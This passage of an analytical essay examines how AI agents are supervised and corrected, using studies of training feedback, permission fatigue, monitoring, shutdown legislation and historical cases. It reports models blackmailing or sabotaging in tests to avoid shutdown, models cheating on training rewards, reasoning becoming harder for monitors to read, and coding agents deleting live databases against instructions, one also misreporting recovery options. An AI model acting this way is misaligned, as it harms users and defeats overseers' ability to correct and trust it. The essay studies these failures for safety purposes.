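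An unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants, so punishing every shortcut would not work. OpenAI is instead setting thresholds for intervening during training. Depending on how serious the misbehaviour is, staff will contain it immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one.

### How much later training can repair

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that early shaping can be repaired. Anthropic had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers asked whether faulty rewards had taught Claude to do this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its training.

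Nearly all of Claude's safety training at that time consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. When the model acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from earlier training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Raters had approved of good behaviour in chats, but the effect did not carry over to an agent's work. This is evidence that early human judgements can have less influence on a model than people fear or hope.

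The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, which gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
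| More examples with explanations | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking because the advice looked least like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and without the rewriting the rate was 19%. Variety also helped, as the model improved faster on the dilemmas when the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, even though it never needed the tools.

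Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether improvements made before reinforcement learning would survive it. They trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution, then put it through reinforcement learning on exercises about avoiding harm. The improvement lasted, and the two kinds of training worked better together. The effects of early training can therefore persist in a language model, as they did in Nikishin's robots, though here the lasting effect was good. The comparison does not show whether order matters, because no version received the documents after reinforcement learning instead.

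Training can improve a model's behaviour on a test much more than its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful for finding remaining problems.

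In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about such training in general. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he says that alignment training often generalises poorly, changing Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This weakens both sides' claims, because an early mistake and its later correction may each stay confined to the situations in which they arose.

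Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. A developer still has to repair those tasks.

When people already know how to measure a fault, retraining a model to correct it can take little computing time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, and they worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

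But the agents could improve their methods only because they had tests to measure the results. For example, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three public benchmarks for privacy violations. OpenAI's release process had no comparable test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the company could not have started a similar search for better methods until it knew what to measure.

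Finding faults may also become harder. OpenAI discovered the cheating in its training runs largely by reading the models' written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A cheating method that never appears in the written reasoning could earn rewards for longer before anyone corrects it.

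### What "early" has to mean

The evidence does not show that the first judgements a model receives fix its behaviour. GPT-4o changed markedly after almost a year in use, and further training cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in the dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. The claim about early judgements holds better if "early" means early in each round of training, before a rewarded behaviour has displaced its alternatives and before the resulting model reaches users. A new reward, a new set of tasks or a change in the weights starts another round. OpenAI therefore needed to examine its thumbs-up reward early in the round that introduced it, even though the model was nearly a year old.

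Before each round of training begins, a developer therefore needs graders that check how an agent reached a result, people or monitors who examine samples as training proceeds, someone with authority to pause the run, and saved copies of the previous model and its training data. If it has these copies, it can restore the old version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Otherwise it has to correct the fault through further training and hope the correction carries over to situations it has not tested.

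The developer does not need to know the right judgements in advance. Christiano and colleagues started with a reward model based only on an untrained agent's behaviour, and improved it as the agent learned. They needed a way to collect and use judgements from the start, but a developer who has one can still learn most of the details from operation.

A new round begins for the shoe firm whenever its supplier updates the model. The firm should keep the fifty invented complaints it used for testing and rerun them after each update, before the new version pays any real refunds. It should also be careful about passing customer ratings to its supplier for training. Customers like refunds, so an agent that learns from their ratings may start paying claims that the firm's policy excludes.

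## How early approvals shape the way people supervise agents

The shoe firm cannot retrain its refund agent's model, but its employees judge the agent's work every day, and each approval can affect how they supervise later refunds. The software may save the approval as a permission, the employee may get into the habit of approving, and the firm may treat a month without problems as a reason to raise the agent's limits. Early approvals can therefore loosen supervision even if the model never changes.

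### Permissions and memories

Many agents ask for approval before a risky action and offer an option such as "always allow". Suppose an employee chooses it when an agent asks to refund $40 for a split sole. She means to allow only small refunds for damaged shoes, but the software saves a rule that lets the agent use the payment tool. When the firm later starts taking returns from trade customers, the same rule lets the agent refund a wholesaler $4,000 without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that such rules reduce fatigue but silently widen what an agent may do.

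Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, suspends the broadest rules. However, they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

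Software can also store past approvals and use them to predict what a person will want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called Hedwig that learns guidelines from a programmer's decisions and adjusts how often the agent asks for input. Such a system could spare the shoe firm's staff hundreds of questions. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If an employee approves twenty goodwill refunds late on a Friday without reading them, the system could learn a preference she does not have.

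A single earlier approval can mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test in which the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something else as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

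Saved rules and memories are the easiest of these effects to reverse, because a firm can delete them in minutes once it finds them. The shoe firm could give each one an owner and an expiry date, so that a permission lapses unless someone renews it.

### How supervision changes with experience

People's habits in supervising agents are hard to observe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of them and covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and on Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from start to finish. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

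Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

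Anthropic suggests that experienced users no longer approve each step but watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action. Other research confirms that supervision takes many forms. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards.

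But the same figures would appear if users had become careless. Someone who no longer checks each step may interrupt only once a mistake has grown large. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's settings at the time steered beginners towards approving each action. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

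The agent's questions do not settle the matter either. An agent that is confidently wrong about a refund will not ask about it.

A count of interventions means little unless someone also knows how many mistakes there were to catch. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so there may simply have been less to correct. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in an agent's work, timing reviews and tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It would also help to know whether people interrupt before or after the damage. For the same people doing comparable tasks, the two explanations predict different results:

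| Measurement | If supervision is improving | If care is declining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that people catch | Holds steady or rises | Falls |
| Time spent on a risky action | Longer than on a routine one | About the same |
| Requests for information when more is at stake | Increase | Stay the same or stop |
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before the damage | Mostly after it |

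Mitchell and colleagues admit that collecting these data is a form of workplace surveillance. Employees who know that their manager times their reviews may also learn to leave the review window open so that they appear to have spent longer reviewing.

### What happens when people approve everything

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

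Fatigue explains only part of this result, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. The requests are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. It looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had turned approval off altogether, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

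The 13.6% figure probably understates what a careful professional would catch. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount contrary evidence, varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

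In a smaller experiment, expertise also helped people catch an agent's mistakes, but experience with agents did not. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers had been warned that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they corrected the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did, which counts against the idea that practice with agents makes people better at supervising them.

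A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but apparently not for long. They corrected a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect holds more generally, the shoe firm can expect its staff to be more vigilant for a short while after a double payment, then less careful again after a run of good refunds.

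The programmers who found the defects spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes versus 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing. A firm that measured supervision by clicks and keystrokes would therefore rate its best reviewers poorly.

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about permissions. Of the 107 who answered, about a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so most still distinguish between actions, or believe they do.

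Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Nobody had asked for seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group was asked only about actions that a model considered doubtful. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

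The group that had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But they had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. In a real month of handling refunds, faults would be much rarer and therefore easier to miss.

The people who set their own rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, because Yan assigned the last participants only to this group. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

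Reviewers seem to do better with fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The gap suggests that they read the plans, but it does not measure how many dangers they catch, because people may reject a plan when they would prefer another approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly finds that approval of each action is already showing strain, and lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives.

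### Green's criticism of human oversight

A formal requirement for human approval can make an organisation less safe if people feel in control when they are not. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms, before language-model agents existed, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, some required human discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

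He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations, typically to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

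The policies then cause harm themselves, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the human who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of whoever bought the system. At the shoe firm, that would be the clerk whose name is on a wrong refund, one of hundreds she approved that day.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval of that justification. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone. His criticism concerns people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. It gives the shoe firm a strong reason to test whether its clerk can spot a wrong refund, but no reason to do without alarms, payment limits or an off-switch.

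### Limits that rise step by step

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a pattern in financial services that they call authority creep. A firm introduces an agent cautiously, then gradually relaxes the confirmation requirements and raises the limits until the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but only the controls of a pilot. Their evidence is an industry article, so how often this happens is unknown, but small changes could easily add up in this way.

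Suppose the shoe firm's pilot handles 20 refunds a day with a limit of $50 each, and a clerk checks ten refunds every Friday. The agent can pay out at most $1,000 a day. Every two months someone raises the limit by half because nothing has gone wrong. After a year the limit is about $570 and the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, so it could pay out $1.14 million a day. The clerk still checks ten refunds every Friday, but they are now 0.07% of the week's total instead of 7%.

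No single increase looked reckless, because each person compared the new limit with the previous one. Few faults were recorded, partly because the checks were weak, and checking ten refunds a week would reveal very few. Joshi and colleagues propose making the limit a rule that only a higher authority can change, so that nobody can raise it by quietly changing the settings. That would at least identify who made the decision. The higher authority should also see the total change since the pilot, or it may approve each small step because it, too, compares the new limit only with the previous one.

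### Two firms with the same agent

In a hypothetical case, two shoe firms start using the same refund agent on the same day. At Ashdown, a clerk approves every refund. Birch lets the agent issue refunds without approval, with alarms for double payments and for refunds larger than the order. Each firm handles 100 refunds a day, and 2% of them are wrong, so each has 60 wrong refunds in the first month.

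Suppose Ashdown's clerk does about as well as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the faults in the first 50 refunds of each day and 5% in the rest. Of the month's 60 faulty refunds, she refuses about seven and approves the others. The firm's records show 2,993 approvals out of 3,000, so the manager concludes that the agent is wrong 0.2% of the time, when the true rate is 2%. Ashdown learns which parts of its policy confuse the agent, because the clerk can explain her refusals, but not how quickly it could stop the agent at full speed, because the agent never works faster than she can click.

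Birch's alarms cover 20 of the 60 faults. Birch learns of each one within minutes, usually after the money has gone, and can correct the causes and practise stopping the agent. The other 40 are refunds of express delivery charges, which the policy excludes. Few customers complain about receiving too much, so Birch may believe it has solved all its problems after solving only the ones it anticipated.

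After a month, each firm finds different things hard to change. Ashdown has told its customers and its insurer that a person checks every refund and, judging by its records, the checks appear to work. Anyone who proposes replacing them seems to be arguing for less safety. The clerk is used to approving refunds, and if the supplier trains a reward model on her approvals, it may learn to give high scores to whatever a tired clerk accepts. Birch has promised instant refunds and moved its staff to other work. To add approvals, it would have to slow the service and find people who still know the policy well. Mitchell and colleagues expect such people to become harder to find, because people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to supervise it.

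Both firms could discover their error by planting 30 faulty refunds during the month, with a block to stop them being paid. If Ashdown's clerk caught three, the firm could estimate that she catches about a tenth of faults, so her seven real refusals would imply about 70 faults, close to the true 60. If Birch's alarms caught ten, or a third, its 20 real alarms would imply 60. The planted faults would have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult for faults nobody has thought of, and the estimates would be rough with such small numbers.

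The firms need to start these tests in the first month. If they wait until the sixth, they can still find out how well their staff supervise the agent, but not whether that supervision has got worse.

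## The argument for having the mechanisms first

Neither Ashdown nor Birch tested its supervision before its agent started work, and after a month neither knew which faults it was missing. Supporters of the precedence claim think firms should work in the opposite order. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent acting at scale can do harm faster than people can build a control once they see the harm.
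2. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
3. Firms cannot add some controls later, or can add them only at much greater cost.
4. Having the controls beforehand costs less than the harm they prevent.

Therefore feedback, audit and shutdown mechanisms must work before an agent acts at scale.

The argument can succeed for a particular agent without all four. The shoe firm can recover some of its double refunds and could add a payment limit in an afternoon, but it would still want the limit from the start because losses mount quickly and the limit is cheap. But the argument fails if the controls cost more than they save, however fast or permanent the harm.

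### Who makes the argument

Perez regards failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as agents, so he wants lawmakers to act now to build the legal means of stopping them. He expects some attempts to stop an agent to fail as well, and asks for backup channels and for measures that contain and repair harm already under way. He finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running.

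The sponsors of shutdown legislation ask for less than some of their supporters do. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, but it does not mention testing that ability before release. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, so a company with its first successful product could operate it at scale for months before the requirement applied.

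*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who says that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". A company can only find out whether a switch is reliable by testing it, so Carson's standard in effect requires companies to test the switch before deployment.

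The sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The bill's emergency powers might not have applied to that case, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Lawyers could argue over whether a test that escapes onto the internet still counts as structured testing.

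### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented evidence about speed comes from a trading program that followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. On August 1, 2012, software that the broker Knight Capital had installed incorrectly over the previous days flooded the stock market with unwanted orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, investigated and gave an unusually full account of what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

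Knight used a program called SMARS to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and never checked whether Power Peg still worked without it.

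In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's on-off setting to activate the new code. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the code. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On August 1, orders using that setting reached the missed server and switched on Power Peg, which sent small orders continuously because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

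In about 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The firm's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Its engineers searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. People who have to improvise a control during a fast failure can therefore make it worse.

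Knight lacked controls at every stage of the response:

- **Detection.** From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named a Power Peg error, all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- **Decision.** Knight had no procedure that told its engineers when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
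- **Halting.** The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off. One of its trading groups already had one that halted certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

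A rule requiring such controls was also in force. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with parts of it from July 2011 and the rest from that November. The rule requires controls that keep out erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit, regular reviews of those controls, and a yearly certificate from the chief executive. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they functioned as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

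Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the August losses, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

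The Knight case is strong evidence that speed makes late controls useless, and equally strong evidence that a requirement on paper does not guarantee a working control. Knight needed someone to break SMARS on purpose in a test and see what stopped it. A law that copied the market access rule for AI agents could produce the same inventories and certificates without anyone running such a test.

A critic could reply that people rarely have to build a control from nothing, but they still have to decide before deployment when to use it. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market, just as the shoe firm can close its agent's access to the bank. Knight mostly lacked a decision about when to do so. Someone could have written one down in an afternoon, but not during the failure, which lasted only 45 minutes.

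A better objection is that many agents are slow. If an agent drafts one letter a day to a supplier, its owner has time to notice a bad letter and decide what to change. A firm can also run a fast agent slowly at first and look for faults while they are small. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days, but the trading programme that the code served only began on August 1, so the earlier stages could not expose the fault.

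### Which actions people can undo

Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends partly on what the firm prepared beforehand:

| What the agent did at the shoe firm | Can anyone undo it? | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the description of a shoe | Yes, in seconds | The earlier description |
| Sent a refund that the bank holds for 30 minutes | Yes, until the hold ends | The hold, and an alert that works within it |
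| Deleted the order database | Yes, if a copy survives | A backup that the agent cannot reach |
| Paid the wrong customer | Partly, since some people will not return the money | A payment limit |
| Wrongly refused a refund for months | The firm can pay late, but cannot give back the months | A complaints channel that somebody reads |
| Emailed one customer's bank details to another | No | A restriction on what the agent can send |

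Two incidents with coding agents show how much recovering a deleted database depends on the backup. In the first, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent did this during a freeze on changes, after being told repeatedly not to make any. The agent told the database's owner, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the system back, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

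In April 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the agent had run into a credential mismatch, and that PocketOS's cloud provider carried out destructive commands without asking for confirmation. The same command deleted the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the provider's chief executive helped restore data, but that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

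The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice it, decide to stop it and press an off-switch. A confirmation step could have prevented the deletion, and a backup out of the agent's reach would have made it only a nuisance. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a stronger argument for limiting what a running agent can do than for having an off-switch. Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. The agent violated its safety rules, and it listed the ones it had broken when the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain itself.

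Agents need controls before deployment when their actions are permanent and could also cause large harm. Permanence alone is a bad test because permanent actions are common and mostly harmless. Employees send emails all day without a shutdown mechanism, even though they cannot unsend them. The firm largely decides how much harm an agent could cause when it chooses which databases, accounts and customer records the agent can reach.

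### What firms can add later

Replit's response shows how quickly a company can add some controls. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the automatic separation of test databases from live ones. His engineers had started rolling it out over the weekend, according to The Stack. Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the live software, according to Fortune. Replit's documentation page *Production databases* says that for most apps the agent now views live data through a read-only copy.

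Replit's remedy after the accident counts against the claim that controls must exist from the start because nobody can add them later. An alert, payment limit or read-only copy still works when added late. It doesn't help customers who have already been harmed, but that is an argument about how fast or permanent the harm is. Replit also could have known the remedy before the accident, since programmers kept test and live databases apart long before they had agents.

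After an agent is deployed, it is harder to create records of what has already happened, provide a fallback for people who have come to depend on the agent, or change the model's trained dispositions, which only its developer can do.

Crane wrote that some of PocketOS's customers cannot run their businesses without its software. Once people rely on a system that much, its operator may be afraid to shut it down even with a working shutdown switch. After a year without refund clerks, for example, Birch could still stop its agent, but it would have nobody left who could pay refunds by hand. It needed to write down the manual procedure, and keep a few people in practice, while it still employed people who knew how.

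The Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as measures such as moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Those options are available only if somebody has kept the backup or earlier version running or ready to run.

Adding mechanisms late is therefore a problem for records, training and fallbacks, but not for most others. Anyone who wants every mechanism in place on the first day has to use the other premises to justify the rest.

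### Train brakes in Britain and America

Railways look like a counterexample to the argument, because they operated for decades before any law required good brakes. On early trains, men applied the brakes by hand on separate vehicles, whereas a continuous brake works on the whole train at once. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. If Parliament had required continuous brakes before the first passenger trains ran, it would have delayed the railways by about forty years.

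Railways were regulated after people had been hurt. Whether they show that society has to operate a technology before regulating it depends on what people learned during the delay. In Britain, this is fairly easy to trace through the debates in Parliament.

Much of the learning came from organised trials. In 1875 a Royal Commission on railway accidents had engineers test competing brakes near Newark. Catskill Archive describes some seventy runs with eight brakes, each on its own specially prepared train. The best stop from about 51 miles an hour took 275 yards. In experiments three years later, a train stopped from 50 miles an hour in 119 yards, Hansard records Lord Belmore telling the House of Lords.

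The Commission recommended in 1877 that the law require every train to be able to stop within 500 yards. It did not specify a brake, so as not to discourage better ones. The Board of Trade, the department that oversaw railways, preferred to persuade the companies. In August 1877 it sent them a list of five conditions for a good brake and told them there was no reason for further delay.

The companies delayed anyway. By March 1880 they had fitted continuous brakes to 28% of their carriages, and the minister told the Commons that he could hardly call their efforts satisfactory (Hansard). In 1881 only 11% of carriages and seven of the 90 companies met the five conditions (Hansard). The London and North Western, one of the largest companies, fitted 600 brakes after the Board's circulars, but an MP complained in another debate that none of them complied (Hansard).

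In June 1889 a collision near Armagh, in Ireland, killed 78 people and injured 260. The excursion train had a continuous brake, but not an automatic one, so it could not hold detached carriages. According to Hansard, the official report that the minister read to the Commons found that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision.

Within months, the UK Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which gave the Board of Trade power to order companies to use continuous brakes that met five requirements. The brake had to act instantly when applied by the driver or guards, apply itself if the connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use, and be made of durable materials. These requirements were almost the same as the conditions of 1877. According to Hansard, the government told the Lords that several brakes already in regular use met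 them all.

So twelve more years of operation and the deaths at Armagh taught lawmakers almost nothing about what to require. They may have needed a year or two after the circular, since the returns for 1878 showed many failures. In 1879 Lord Norton warned that "nothing should be done to check experiment", but even he thought Parliament could insist on the five conditions. The rest of the delay happened because companies didn't want to pay and ministers preferred not to force them.

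Waiting also made the eventual change more expensive. Belmore warned in 1879 that Parliament should legislate before companies fitted more of the wrong brakes. By 1889, according to Hansard, 22% of the vehicles on English lines had continuous brakes that failed the conditions, and another 18% had none. Replacing a brake that a company has just bought costs more than buying the right one first, and the company has a reason to defend its choice.

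The American delay was more excusable. US railroads carried mostly freight, and men had to ride the moving cars to work the brakes. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that Westinghouse adapted his passenger brake to long freight trains only around 1887. Congress could not have required a working freight brake before then. The first national accident statistics, in 1889 and 1890, then showed how dangerous the job was, and Congress passed a law in 1893.

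Even so, the U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* gave companies until January 1898 to comply and allowed extensions. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that one trainman in 115 died at work in 1893, and that the law took full effect only in August 1900. By Aldrich's figures, deaths connected with braking fell from 3.25 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 2.03 in 1901. Not all of this decline was due to the law, since railroads had started to install the new equipment after 1888, partly because it made them more productive.

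Railways therefore support a qualified version of the precedence claim. Nobody can require a control before it exists, and trials are needed to discover which one works. Once that is known, waiting for accidents leads to more deaths and teaches very little. Lord Norton observed that "the art of increasing speed had outstripped the art of stopping". In the meantime, a company with poor brakes could have run its trains more slowly, a middle course between banning trains and letting them run at any speed.

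Engineers already understood most of the controls missing from the cases above, as they understood brakes by 1877. Knight needed a second technician and an automatic limit, Replit needed separate databases, and PocketOS needed a confirmation step and a protected backup. Training a capable model to accept shutdown in every situation is closer to the freight brake before 1887. Developers can test for resistance to shutdown and reduce it, but nobody can yet build a model that would satisfy a law requiring a guarantee. Those models are better compared to the slower train, with their access and autonomy limited to what outside controls can manage.

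Comparing agents to trains understates the risk from agents in one respect. A fault in a widely used model is present in every customer's agent at once, while a defective brake endangers only one train and whatever it hits. Learning from accidents would therefore do more harm with agents than with trains.

### What the mechanisms cost

Controls look like better value in hindsight, after a disaster they could have prevented. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have caught the missed server and averted Knight's losses, and the check would have taken only a technician's time. But every broker has to pay for such checks on every release, including the many that would have gone well anyway. A fair estimate needs the chance of a failure as well as its size, and nobody has good figures for agents.

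The drawback developers mention most is delay. If the shoe firm spends three weeks building alerts and running drills, its customers wait three weeks longer for quick refunds. Waiting does more harm when the agent's job is to find security flaws before criminals do. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, argues the opposite in Lieu's announcement: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets.

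Beall may be right that controls give a company a commercial advantage with customers who can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. But if that advantage were reliable enough, companies would build the controls without a law. Most of Britain's railway companies put off buying the brakes, even though they too had an interest in safe trains. The case for requiring controls by law is strongest where the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers and so cannot reward it for being careful.

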